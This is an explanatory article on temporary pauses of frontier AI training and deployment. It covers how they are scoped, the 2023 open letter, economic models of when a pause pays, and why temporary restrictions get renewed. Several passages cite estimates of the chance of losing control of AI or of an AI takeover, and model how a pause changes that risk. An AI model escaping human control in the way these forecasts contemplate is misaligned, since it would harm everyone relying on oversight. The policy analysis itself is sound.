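# Temporary Moratoria on Frontier AI Deployment: Design, Duration and Mission Creep

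## What a temporary moratorium on AI deployment is

A temporary moratorium on AI deployment, also called a pause, is a time-limited suspension of the release or use of advanced AI systems. A legislature can impose one by law, a regulator can impose one by order, or companies can agree on one among themselves. The usual case for a moratorium is that a safety question about the system is open, that researchers could answer it within months or a few years, and that deploying the system before then would be hard to undo. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of waiting to learn more before making a hard-to-reverse decision. The usual worry is that a restriction people accept for half a year may still be in place five years later, and that its defenders may by then be giving reasons nobody mentioned at the start.

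### Where a halt can fall

Proposals for a pause mostly concern frontier models, meaning AI models among the most capable at the time. Lawmakers have set the threshold in two ways. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later adjustments. Under *Article 3* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, a model has "high-impact capabilities" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models on record.

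A developer can check a model against California's computing threshold before training begins, but more companies will cross that threshold as computing gets cheaper. A moratorium written for a handful of firms could therefore come to bind dozens without anybody voting to widen it. California's legislators anticipated this and told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates by January 2027 and every year after that. The European wording doesn't need such updates, but a developer cannot be sure in advance whether it will cover a new model.

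In training, a developer runs large amounts of data through a model and adjusts its numerical parameters. Pre-training, in which the model acquires its basic abilities, is the longest and most expensive stage. A halt on training stops developers from creating new, stronger models. Customers can still use finished models, and engineers can still build products around them or connect them to new tools. Smaller experiments may also continue, as they did when Anthropic postponed a pre-training run in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

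Companies often put a finished model to work internally before offering it to customers. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available for use only within the developing organisation. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, predicts that the most advanced future systems will all be deployed internally first. A halt at this stage would let a company test a new model but not otherwise use it, while older models stayed in use inside and outside the company. This is probably the hardest kind of halt to define, because testing a model and using it overlap. An employee who asks a new model to write the code for an experiment is arguably doing both.

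A halt on release (also called external deployment) keeps a model from customers and the public but allows all earlier stages, including internal use, to continue. The developer may train a successor and use the withheld model to help build it. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and that they may let internal systems read private code or start training runs, which they would never allow a customer's chatbot to do. Once a model is on sale, users complain about it, researchers probe it and journalists write about it, but outsiders learn little about a model used only internally. A moratorium on release could therefore leave some of the riskiest uses in place and remove the public's view of them. It would do little for anyone who worries mainly about losing control of automated AI research, and less about misuse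 by customers.

A moratorium's scope depends heavily on how it defines "deploy". The Californian text in AGORA defines it as making a model available to a third party, except when the main purpose is to let that party develop or evaluate the model. A moratorium using this definition would allow outside testing, which suits a pause meant for research, but would not restrict internal use. SB 53 deals with internal use separately by requiring large developers to send the state's emergency office a summary of their risk assessments, by default every three months. European law has a broader term, "putting into service", which includes supplying a system for one's own use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* found that in most cases "deploy" could be read to cover more than public release, but Kwon and Casper found a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, under which regulators could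 enforce the rules only after a developer had released a system externally. Drafters who want to cover internal use would therefore be safer including it explicitly.

### How it differs from a ban, a licence, a staged release and a recall

A permanent ban has no planned end, and its supporters need not specify what finding would change their minds. Political campaigns can ask for both a pause and a permanent ban. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes a push by US senator Bernie Sanders to force a pause and also make the most advanced AI illegal.

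Under a licensing regime, release is prohibited by default, but the regulator can permit it for one applicant at a time. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called for such a regime in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). Developers would get a licence to deploy a powerful system only after proving it safe, secure and ethical. Licensing can be permanent, and a developer that meets the standard can deploy without waiting for its rivals, whereas a moratorium holds back all developers, however careful, until it ends. If the regulator never grants a licence, the regime is in effect a moratorium.

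In a staged release, the developer gives a model to a few vetted users first and widens access later. The developer can therefore learn from real use from the first day, which a complete halt on release would prevent. A recall applies to a system that has already been released. Under the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, it means getting the system back from those who have it, taking it out of service or disabling it, whereas a "withdrawal" stops a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Moratoria ordinarily stop deployments that have not happened yet, but a two-month order to switch off a model already on sale would be both a recall and a moratorium.

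US proposals for a "moratorium on state AI laws" would suspend regulation of AI, not AI itself. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes one example, a three-year freeze in a draft bill.

### The parts of a moratorium, and the open letter of 2023

Drafters have to settle seven matters in every moratorium, though they often leave some open. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the best-known proposal in AI, is an example. The Future of Life Institute published this open letter in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest model. The letter asked for a halt on training rather than deployment, but the same seven matters apply.

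| Part | What it settles | The letter of March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Why the pause starts now | A race between labs to build systems that rival humans at general tasks |
| Scope | Which activity, models and actors stop | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, at all labs |
| Stated purpose | The question to answer or safeguard to build | Shared safety protocols under independent audit |
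| Term | The first announced length | At least six months |
| Who decides | Who starts, renews and ends it | The labs, or governments if the labs could not act quickly |
| Exit condition | The date, finding or decision that ends it | Not given |
| Default at expiry | What happens if nobody acts when the term runs out | Not given |

The last row matters because it determines which side has to assemble a majority. Supporters need one to keep a restriction with a sunset clause, which makes it lapse on a set date unless renewed, while opponents need one to end a restriction that continues by default.

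The letter was most specific about purpose. Labs and independent experts were to "jointly develop and implement a set of shared safety protocols" so that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a demanding standard to meet in six months. The pause had to be "public and verifiable" and include all the key actors. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". The institute did not name an agency, a legal power or a method of verification.

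The letter named no exit condition either. The closest it came was an earlier sentence saying that developers should build powerful systems only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable. If that is the exit condition, the pause would last as long as the doubt did, and "at least six months" would be the minimum of an indefinite term. A footnote gives examples of society having "hit pause", but they don't make the exit condition any clearer. It lists human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous) and eugenics, which hardly anyone expects to resume.

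Nine days after the letter's date, the institute answered some of the questions in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The pause would not cover AI research in general or systems already on the market. The institute suggested defining "more powerful than GPT-4" by a threshold of computing power, saying that most researchers considered the amount of computation used in training a good proxy for how powerful the resulting system would be.

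Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatures on 29 March; the institute had 27,565 by early May and over 30,000 by September. No leading developer announced a pause in response, and no government imposed one. In April, Gizmodo reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the company was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time". OpenAI gave no sign of having stopped because of the letter, and outsiders could not tell compliance from an ordinary gap between training runs. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*, Altman also objected that OpenAI was "doing other things on top of GPT-4" whose safety issues the letter had left out. This is a reasonable objection to any halt that covers only the training of new models.

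Six months after its open letter calling for a pause, the Future of Life Institute could point to hearings in the US Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a stronger draft of the EU's AI law. But Gary Marcus, a psychologist who signed the letter, said, "No new laws have passed." Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that the companies admitted a pause might be needed but were "unable or unwilling to say when or even how such a slowdown might occur".

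### When a longer pause becomes mission creep

If the labs had stopped, an extension would have kept the pause in force beyond the six months first announced. Widening would have applied it to more products, actors or activities, such as the sale of finished models as well as the training of new ones. A purpose shift would have kept it in force for a reason other than its stated purpose. Mission creep covers widening, purpose shift, and any extension that the stated purpose does not justify.

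An extension by itself is weak evidence of creep. The first term is an estimate of how long some research will take, made before the research is done. If a team needs nine months for what it hoped to finish in six, it has misjudged the work without changing its aim, and ending the pause on the original date would waste the time already spent. A pause can also creep within its original term if its purpose changes, for example if officials start using it in the third month to shelter domestic firms from foreign competitors.

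A better test than how long a pause has lasted is whether the reason now offered for it would have justified it at the start. If the pause proposed in the 2023 letter had reached a seventh month, unfinished safety protocols would easily pass this test, since the pause was meant for developing them. An unready regulator would be a doubtful reason. The letter did call for new regulatory authorities, but as work to be done in parallel with the pause, and the Future of Life Institute conceded within days that this work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". A pause lasting until governments had finished it would have been a different request, and some signatories might have refused to sign. Job losses should fail the test, because no safety protocol would prevent them. Yet a determined supporter could cite the letter's opening paragraphs, which raise the question of whether we should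 automate away all the jobs. The test therefore depends on how the original purpose was stated, and a long preamble of grievances makes almost any later reason look like an original one.

Testers looking for one danger may find another that nobody knew about when the moratorium began. Even if the new danger might have been an excellent reason for the original moratorium, the cautious course is to treat it as grounds for a new one, with its own purpose and term, and to ask whoever approved the first to approve the second.

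A good reason for a moratorium does not settle how long it should last, because the drawbacks of waiting change over time. The institute argued in 2023 that other countries could not catch up within six months, but that argument would not support an extension into a second or third year. Widening a moratorium's scope counts as mission creep even when it serves the original purpose, because the people who accepted the first scope did not accept the larger one. It may still be the right decision. If developers respond to a halt on release by doing the dangerous work internally, extending the halt to internal use may be the only way to preserve its purpose, but those in charge should have to argue for the extension openly.

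### Why the matter is live in late 2026

People inside the AI companies have since joined the argument. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which holds that society may need "the option to buy time". Berkowitz reported that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind all endorsed a slower pace on the same day in September. Anthropic then delayed pre-training its next model until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still maintains that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes this line and answers that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. The question will reach a new US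 Congress, with Democratic majorities in both houses, in January 2027. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, but the roundup adds that it is still unclear what the new majority will do about AI.

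## Models of when a pause is worth its cost

### Option value

The economic theory of waiting began with Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which considered a planner who must decide whether to develop a wilderness before anyone knows how much people will value it in its natural state. A planner who waits a year can still build a dam, and may know more by then, but a flooded valley cannot be recovered. A planner who compares only today's expected benefits and costs overlooks the value of deciding later with better information, and so develops too readily. Arrow and Fisher called this value quasi-option value, which many writers shorten to option value. Their result holds even if the planner is not averse to risk. The French economist Claude Henry published much the same conclusion that year.

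Waiting has option value only when a decision is uncertain and hard to reverse and, as the OECD points out, when there is also an opportunity to learn. A pause on AI therefore has little option value if developers could recall a faulty model before it did much harm, and none if nobody would learn anything during the pause. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gave the rule that companies should invest only when deferring would cost more than the information gained by waiting is worth. This rule applies directly to AI deployment.

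Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved their results for simple cases, such as an all-or-nothing choice. When a planner can choose how much to develop, the possibility of learning doesn't always favour doing less now. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it fails when people are very reluctant to trade consumption now for consumption later. The OECD also counts some of a policy's own costs as irreversible. If a pause withholds a model that would have helped to cure a disease, the deaths of patients who could have been saved are as permanent as the loss of the valley.

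### A worked example

Suppose a developer has finished a model that has a 10% chance of being harmful. The model will be worth 100 to society if it is safe and −400 if it is harmful. Releasing it at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50, so a planner who could learn nothing more by waiting would release it.

Now suppose that researchers can examine the model during a pause that costs 2 a month. If the model is harmful, the chance that they have discovered this by month T is 1 − exp(−T/3), which is about 63% after three months and 86% after six. They scrap a model they find to be harmful, for a value of 0 instead of −400. The expected value of pausing for T months, and then releasing the model unless they have found a fault, is

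90 − 40 exp(−T/3) − 2T

The 90 is the expected benefit from a safe model, the middle term is the expected harm that researchers still miss, and 2T is the cost of waiting.

| Length of pause | Expected value, research as above | Expected value, research eight times slower |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| 3 months | 69 | 49 |
| 6 months | 73 | 47 |
| 12 months | 65 | 42 |
| 18 months | 54 | 35 |
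| 24 months | 42 | 27 |

The best length is about 5.7 months, when the expected harm removed by another month of research equals the loss from another month's delay. A pause of that length has a value of about 73. If testers have found nothing after six months, they can lower their estimate of the chance of harm from 10% to about 1.5%, so further tests are unlikely to find much. After about 20 months, the losses from delay exceed anything the pause could have gained, and the planner would have done better to release the model on the first day.

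If research is eight times slower (24 in place of 3 in the formula), no pause is worth its cost, even though the AI model is just as dangerous as before. The first month reduces expected harm by about 1.6 but costs 2, and later months reduce it by less. The case for a pause therefore depends as much on the speed of research as on the danger. With these stakes, a pause is worthwhile only if researchers would need less than 20 months on average to find a fault.

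The case for a pause also depends on the harm being hard to reverse. If a quick recall could limit the damage from a harmful model to 40, immediate release would be worth 86, and even the faster research would not justify a pause.

The example is simpler than any real case. It assumes no false alarms, but if researchers wrongly rejected a quarter of safe models, the whole gain from the best pause would disappear. It also keeps the monthly cost constant, though in practice the cost might rise as rivals who had not paused caught up. The formula includes the cost of the full pause even if researchers find the fault in the first week. Finally, it assumes they can only scrap a faulty model, and the pause would be worth more if engineers could repair it.

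### Learning by waiting and learning from use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy of many sectors, each of which can adopt a technology that raises productivity but might be open to disastrous misuse. Society learns about the danger over time, but sectors that have adopted the technology may be unable to switch back after a disaster. The best path in this model is gradual and typically convex, with a few sectors adopting early and the pace quickening later. If the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress calls for slower adoption, because sectors that cannot switch back would suffer more damage.

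Firms adopt AI too quickly when they don't bear all of the damage it causes. A single rule for every sector helps, but Acemoglu and Lensman found that it generally cannot produce the best outcome. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, they tentatively favoured a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions on its use in particular sectors. This is a stronger argument for slow deployment, and perhaps for a moratorium on a few dangerous uses, than for a halt everywhere.

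The main objection to all such arguments is that people learn about some harms only from use. Gans (2025) assumed in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* that regulators discover harms through real-world adoption, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Under this assumption, faster adoption is generally better because regulators discover harms sooner and can react sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if adoption is reversible. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary by Economic Policy, the journal that published the paper, gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples of harms that are hard to assess outside a real market.

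The worked example shows roughly how much this objection matters. If researchers could find only half of harmful models before release, however long they had, the best pause would shrink to 3.6 months and the gain would fall from 23 to 7. If they could find fewer than about 15%, no pause would be worthwhile. The case for a pause therefore depends on which harm it is meant to address. A small team of specialists can test whether a model helps a novice to make a pathogen without releasing it to millions of people. But nobody can find out in a laboratory how a model will affect schools, so a moratorium on release until those effects are understood would remove the main way of learning about them.

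Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, accepts that the unintended consequences of AI are likely to be hard to reverse, but proposes small experiments instead of a pause, while we can still limit the damage. A moratorium that exempted supervised trials would keep much of the benefit of such experiments. In another model, Gans found that holding firms liable for harm afterwards works better in many scenarios than restricting them beforehand. That seems right for ordinary harms, but the threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent against damage larger than everything a company owns.

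*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model. A firm decides how far to scale up a technology in each period and cannot scale it back. Both the firm and the regulator learn as the scale grows and as time passes, though the firm may know more. The two kinds of learning can depend on each other, since a side effect may become visible only after years of use, even if a product reaches a billion users in its first month.

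The firm in this model is more willing to take risks than society would like, because it bears too little of the harm or captures too much of the gain. A regulator who does not know what the firm knows does best with an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale that the regulator revises as evidence arrives. The cap follows the path the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology directly. A firm that goes slower than the cap wants more evidence before committing, and society gains from that caution too. An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), recommended a fixed tax on research and development up to a hard quota.

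A pause is a speed limit whose cap stays flat for a time. Koh and Sanguanmoo also proved that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive limit is the only one of the policies with this worst-case guarantee that a regulator would not later have reason to replace. The result is useful to anyone worried about mission creep, but it assumes a regulator who wants what is best for society.

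Koh and Sanguanmoo consider the 2023 open letter premature in hindsight, because stronger systems have not caused significant harm and scaling them up has taught people a great deal. But hindsight is a poor way to judge a precaution, because a pause can be worthwhile even if it usually looks unnecessary afterward. In the worked example, the pause is worth having even though the model turns out to be safe nine times in ten, and each time the six months look wasted. Their point about learning is more convincing, since a halt on stronger models would also have delayed whatever researchers learned by building them.

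### Bostrom on short and long pauses

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He starts with the harm of waiting, since about 170,000 people die every day. He supposes that a superintelligence under human control could cure ageing, which would raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. If the only choices were to launch immediately or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is slightly more than 40.

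Bostrom then allows for delay. Let p₀ be the chance of catastrophe if developers launch today and r the rate at which safety research reduces it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). The delay that gives people the longest expected lives is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if this is negative. The formula implies that developers should launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If research halves the risk every year, that threshold is about 3%. If research removes only a tenth of the risk each year, it is about 19%, because people die while they wait for the risk to fall further. The table gives some of Bostrom's results.

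| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

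In this model, long delays make sense only when the starting risk is high and research is fairly slow but still useful. Fast research soon makes further delay unnecessary. If research achieves almost nothing, waiting usually loses more lives than it saves, as in the worked example, where slow research removed the case for any pause.

These results are much less sensitive to assumptions for short pauses than for long ones. With a 20% starting risk that halves every year, the best delay is 2.6 years. It stays at 2.6 if people discount the future at 3% a year, and falls to 1.9 if life after the launch is also twice as good. With an 80% starting risk that falls by 1% a year, the best delay is 14 years. It rises to 76 with the same discount rate, and falls to 27 if life after the launch is also twice as good. A government could therefore get almost any answer about a long pause by choosing the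 discount rate.

A more elaborate version separates the time before developers can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability across the board, from a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it fully. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study it and use it to help them. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which suits a moratorium on deployment better than one on training. In many of the cases, the best pause is exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years, but these lengths come largely from the assumptions. Bostrom assumes that risk falls at 70% a year for the first 3.6 months and at 25% for the year after that, and that research then slows sharply, so the best pause often ends when one of these periods of faster progress does.

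Bostrom also replaces the fixed date with a series of imperfect safety tests whose results determine when to launch. Testing improved the expected outcome in all eight scenarios, though by less than 4%. It lengthened the average wait from 1.3 years to 3.2 in one scenario and shortened it from 6.3 years to 4.2 in another. An exit condition that depends on findings can therefore shorten a pause as well as lengthen it, provided that those in charge act on the results.

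In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent. A more basic problem is that the paper's calculations give no weight to future generations. In a note to the online version, Bostrom says he had planned to include an analysis focused on existential risk, but it would have made the text too long. He had argued in 2003 that, once future people count, even very long delays can in theory be right if they make extinction less likely. But counting future people does not reduce the acceptable risk to zero. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

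### How productive safety research has to be

The speed of research decides the result in both the worked example and Bostrom's table, but nobody has measured it. The economist Li Gan built a model around this unknown in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). In the model, a laboratory divides its computing power among serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. The model covers the period from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that outdoes top experts at virtually every mental task. Its numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which estimates that this period would last 18 months if nobody slows down, with a 75% chance of losing control of AI during it.

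Gan separates the danger of operating the present model from the danger of taking the next step to a stronger one. A pause in development removes the danger of the next step while it lasts, but the existing model stays in use. The value of one more month of pause is

m × A − w

where m is the rate at which a month's research reduces later danger, A is the total danger still ahead, and w is the danger of standing still for a month. At the start of the period w is tiny and nearly all of the danger lies ahead, so waiting is a bargain. By month 16 the model in use is so dangerous, and so little danger remains ahead, that a further month does more harm than good.

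In Gan's main scenario, pausing development for 12 months at the very start and moving the freed computing power to safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. This seems to contradict Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause late. They differ partly because Bostrom's late pause comes before full deployment, while the dangerous model stays in operation during Gan's late pause. Halting deployment would presumably make w smaller and a late pause more attractive.

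The two also differ over whether lessons from weak models still apply to strong ones. Gan tried a version in which research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period and half of what researchers learn at the beginning is useless by then. The best time to start the pause moved to month 9, but the chance of catastrophe was 27% when starting then and 30% when starting immediately. In this version, choosing the wrong month raises the chance of catastrophe far less than not pausing at all.

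Gan estimated the productivity of research by working backwards from another of the AI Futures Project's judgements, that a system of independent risk assessments could reduce the risk from 75% to about 40%. If that system is treated as a year's pause, each month of research at the usual level removes about 8% of all later risk. Gan acknowledges that this figure is based on opinion.

### Overhang

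While developers wait, chipmakers keep producing chips and researchers keep having ideas. When the pause ends, developers may be able to do in weeks what would otherwise have taken many months. This stored-up capacity is known as an overhang. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project warns that computing power left unused under an international agreement could cause a very fast burst of progress once the agreement ends. Bostrom adds that society would have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems. In the worst case he describes, a pause lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, where nobody could govern them.

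Gan tested the effect of faster catching up in a case where safety research produces nothing, so a pause can change only the timing of development. Computing power doubles every six months throughout. A year's pause at the start still reduced the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the laboratory later spent less time at each of the most dangerous levels. A pause that began after month 13 raised the risk.

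The first of these results assumes that a step to a stronger model is no more dangerous when developers rush it, which many critics would reject. Gan concedes that catching up faster could add risk if rushing makes each step more dangerous. Rushing probably does, because testers would have less time with each model before the next one arrived.

A more convincing reply is that developers need not use all of the stored-up capacity for development. After a year's pause, the laboratory in Gan's model can follow its original schedule, one year late, with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety research or customers. Overhang is thus mainly an argument against ending a pause all at once. A regulator could follow the pause with a speed limit of the kind that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend. Drafters would need to include this limit from the start, because a limit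 added as the pause was running out would look like mission creep, and might well be.

The objection is also weaker against a halt on release. Developers can go on training models, so their computing power does not sit idle. But the models the public uses fall further behind those inside the companies, and customers could receive a year's progress in one day. A staged release at the end of the moratorium would make that change more gradual.

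In the worked example, an overhang that doubled the monthly cost of waiting would shorten the best pause to 3.6 months and reduce the gain from 23 to about 14. It would remove the case for any pause only if it added more than 11 to the monthly cost.

### What models can and cannot settle

Models of when a pause is worthwhile are useful for exposing gaps in arguments on both sides. Supporters of a pause should be able to say what researchers will do during it, roughly how soon they expect results, and why limited use could not produce the same results. People who oppose every pause have to explain why even a few months of fast, inexpensive research would not justify one.

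The probabilities used in these models have to come from outside them, and estimates vary widely. Gan compares the AI Futures Project's 75% with a forecasting group's 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and with surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10%. The questions differ somewhat, but a pause will not show which group is right about a catastrophe that has not happened. Testing can more realistically improve estimates of how much a given piece of safety work reduces the danger, and a moratorium's stated purpose could include measuring this.

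Drafters also have to choose between fixing a pause's length and fixing the risk it allows. With a fixed end date, nobody knows how dangerous the model will be when the pause ends. If a regulator instead allows progress only while the risk stays below a ceiling, the length becomes uncertain. Gan set such a ceiling so that it would delay development by 12 months if research went as expected. The delay grew to 25 months when research was half as productive as expected, and to 52 months when it was a quarter as productive. The 52-month delay would serve the original purpose exactly, but many who had agreed to one year would feel deceived.

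In the worked example, the planner ends the pause on the best day, which real governments may not manage. Suppose a legislature approves a six-month pause that might end up lasting three years. The pause is worth 73 if it ends on time and 18 if it lasts three years. The legislature would do better to allow immediate release if it thought the chance of an overrun was higher than about 41%.

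## Why temporary restrictions outlast their terms

### The arithmetic of renewal

A six-month pause can become a three-year pause without anybody voting for three years. Legislators only have to vote for another six months, five times. Suppose each term lasts m months and the chance of renewal at the end of each term is r. The first term runs for certain, the second with probability r, the third with probability r², and so on. The expected duration is therefore

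m + mr + mr² + … = m/(1 − r)

The table applies this to a term of six months.

| Chance of renewal each time | Expected duration | Chance of ending on time | Chance of lasting over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 months | 50% | 2% |
| 80% | 30 months | 20% | 26% |
| 90% | 60 months | 10% | 53% |
| 95% | 120 months | 5% | 74% |

Small differences in r matter most when r is high. Raising r from 50% to 55% adds a little more than a month to the expected duration, but raising it from 90% to 95% adds five years. In the earlier example, a six-month pause that legislators renewed at random would be worth less than immediate release once the chance of renewal passed about 69%.

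The formula assumes that r, the chance of renewal, stays the same from term to term, which is reasonable if a legislature renews out of habit. If research is going well, r should fall with each term. The formula also doesn't prove that short terms are better, because a twelve-month term doubles the expected duration of a six-month one only if r is the same for both. Researchers who have had twelve months are less likely to need more time than those who have had six.

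### The default at expiry

Jacob Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) points out that temporary and permanent laws differ formally only in what happens if nobody acts. That difference is large in practice because blocking a bill is much easier than passing one. In the first US Congress, Elbridge Gerry argued that if an act imposing import duties had no expiry date, the president or a single house could block its repeal. A moratorium that continues by default has the same protection, even after most legislators have turned against it.

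Drafters can undo much of the effect of a sunset clause. *The political turmoil* (Kotler Hadari, 2020) describes a temporary Israeli measure that let security guards take their work guns home. The public security minister could extend it without a vote in parliament, and ministers had been doing so for five years. The legal scholar Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov told Kotler Hadari that 68 temporary Israeli laws had expiry clauses that left their duration unclear. Legislators can also renew many measures in one package. The Tax Policy Center's *What are tax extenders* notes that when many US tax provisions expire together, Congress is less likely to consider each on its merits.

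People also seem readier to keep a measure than to adopt it. Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020), in *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*, asked 1,206 Jewish Israelis whether interrogators should be able to use physical means on terrorism suspects. Approval was 59.2% when the policy was new, but 74.8% approved of continuing it when it was already in force, even though the researchers gave respondents no evidence that it had worked. Approval did not differ significantly between a policy in force for six months and one in force for five years, which gives some support to treating r as constant. But 74.8% is not an estimate of r, because a parliament with those opinions would adopt the policy and then renew it every time.

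*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models renewal as depending on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would apply once a temporary law expires, not on the temporary law itself. Legislators who dislike an AI moratorium might therefore still renew it if the alternative were no rules at all. They would find it easier to let the moratorium lapse if a licensing or testing law were ready to replace it. On this account, a legislature that wants a moratorium to end on time should write the replacement law while the moratorium is in force.

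### Groups that gain, and officials who take the blame

Lobbyists can profit when a measure is temporary. The Tax Policy Center's *The Perpetual, Immortal, Eternal, Never-Ending Tax Extenders* describes a lobbyist who sat looking miserable as negotiators finished the tax reform of 1986. He had won three amendments for a client, but they were permanent, so the client no longer needed him. Gersen adds that legislators may gain more in total from a series of short deals with interest groups than from one long deal.

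A halt on AI release would benefit developers whose best models were already on the market and any auditors it kept in work. But companies with finished models they could not sell would oppose it, and they would be rich and organised. Tax breaks lack such opponents because each taxpayer loses too little from them to organise against renewal. A closer comparison is the US ban on certain assault weapons, which the gun lobby fought with determination. Congress let the ban lapse in 2004, at the end of its ten-year term. Interest groups are therefore probably a weaker reason to expect repeated renewal of an AI moratorium than of a tax break.

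Officials have a different reason to prolong a restriction. If a regulator ends a moratorium and the released model causes a disaster, everyone will know who signed the order. Renewing it carries less risk of blame, because few of the people who would have benefited from the model will know what they lost. Motsenok and colleagues relay a related argument from earlier legal scholars that a sunset clause lets cautious policymakers act in a crisis while leaving the accountability for later. Whoever holds office when the term ends has to take the risk that the first official avoided.

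This mechanism rests more on reasoning than on measurement, but the worked example indicates how strong it could be. In that example, the best pause was 5.7 months for a planner who counted all the losses from delay, while an official who counted only a tenth of them would choose 12.6 months. An official who counted none would never end the pause, since another month of tests always removes a little more risk.

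### Purposes that nobody can fulfil

Israel's government declared a state of emergency in 1948, and Kotler Hadari reported in 2020 that parliament had extended it every year since. A country with lasting security problems can always find grounds to say an emergency continues. Legal scholars cited by Motsenok and colleagues argue more generally that the line between emergency and normal life usually proves less clear than lawmakers expected, and that people get used to the emergency rules.

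The 2023 open letter's standard, "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", would also have made the pause hard to end, because a regulator who wanted to continue it could always point to a danger that nobody had tested for. A precise purpose can also be too hard to achieve, but then everyone can see that the research has failed and argue about whether to go on.

If people can learn about the harm only from use, as Gans assumed, a moratorium on release can also prevent the research needed to end it. The same lack of knowledge that justified the first term would then justify a second, and r could stay close to 100% even if everyone acted in good faith.

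Gersen describes a problem that arises when legislators use a temporary law to find out how people would respond to a permanent one. People who benefit from the law rush to use it before it expires, while people it burdens may wait for it to end. Legislators then see more response to a benefit, and less to a burden, than a permanent law would produce, so they mistakenly extend the benefit or end the burden. A developer who expected a halt to last six months might similarly hold back a finished model and build none of the testing facilities that a permanent rule would require. Regulators would learn little about how the industry would behave under a longer halt. Gersen expects temporary laws to yield better information when they simply give outside scientists time to work.

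### New reasons at renewal

A measure's supporters may give a different reason for each extension. In the summer of 2020, Israel's public security minister, Amir Ohana, extended the measure on guards' guns, saying that the coming annexation of the Jordan Valley would increase citizens' need for weapons. That could hardly have been the reason when his predecessor introduced the measure years earlier. The government soon dropped the annexation plan, so the new reason no longer applied. Campaigners complained that nobody had collected data on the measure's effects. Without such data, it is hard to show that the original reason no longer holds, and supporters can easily add another.

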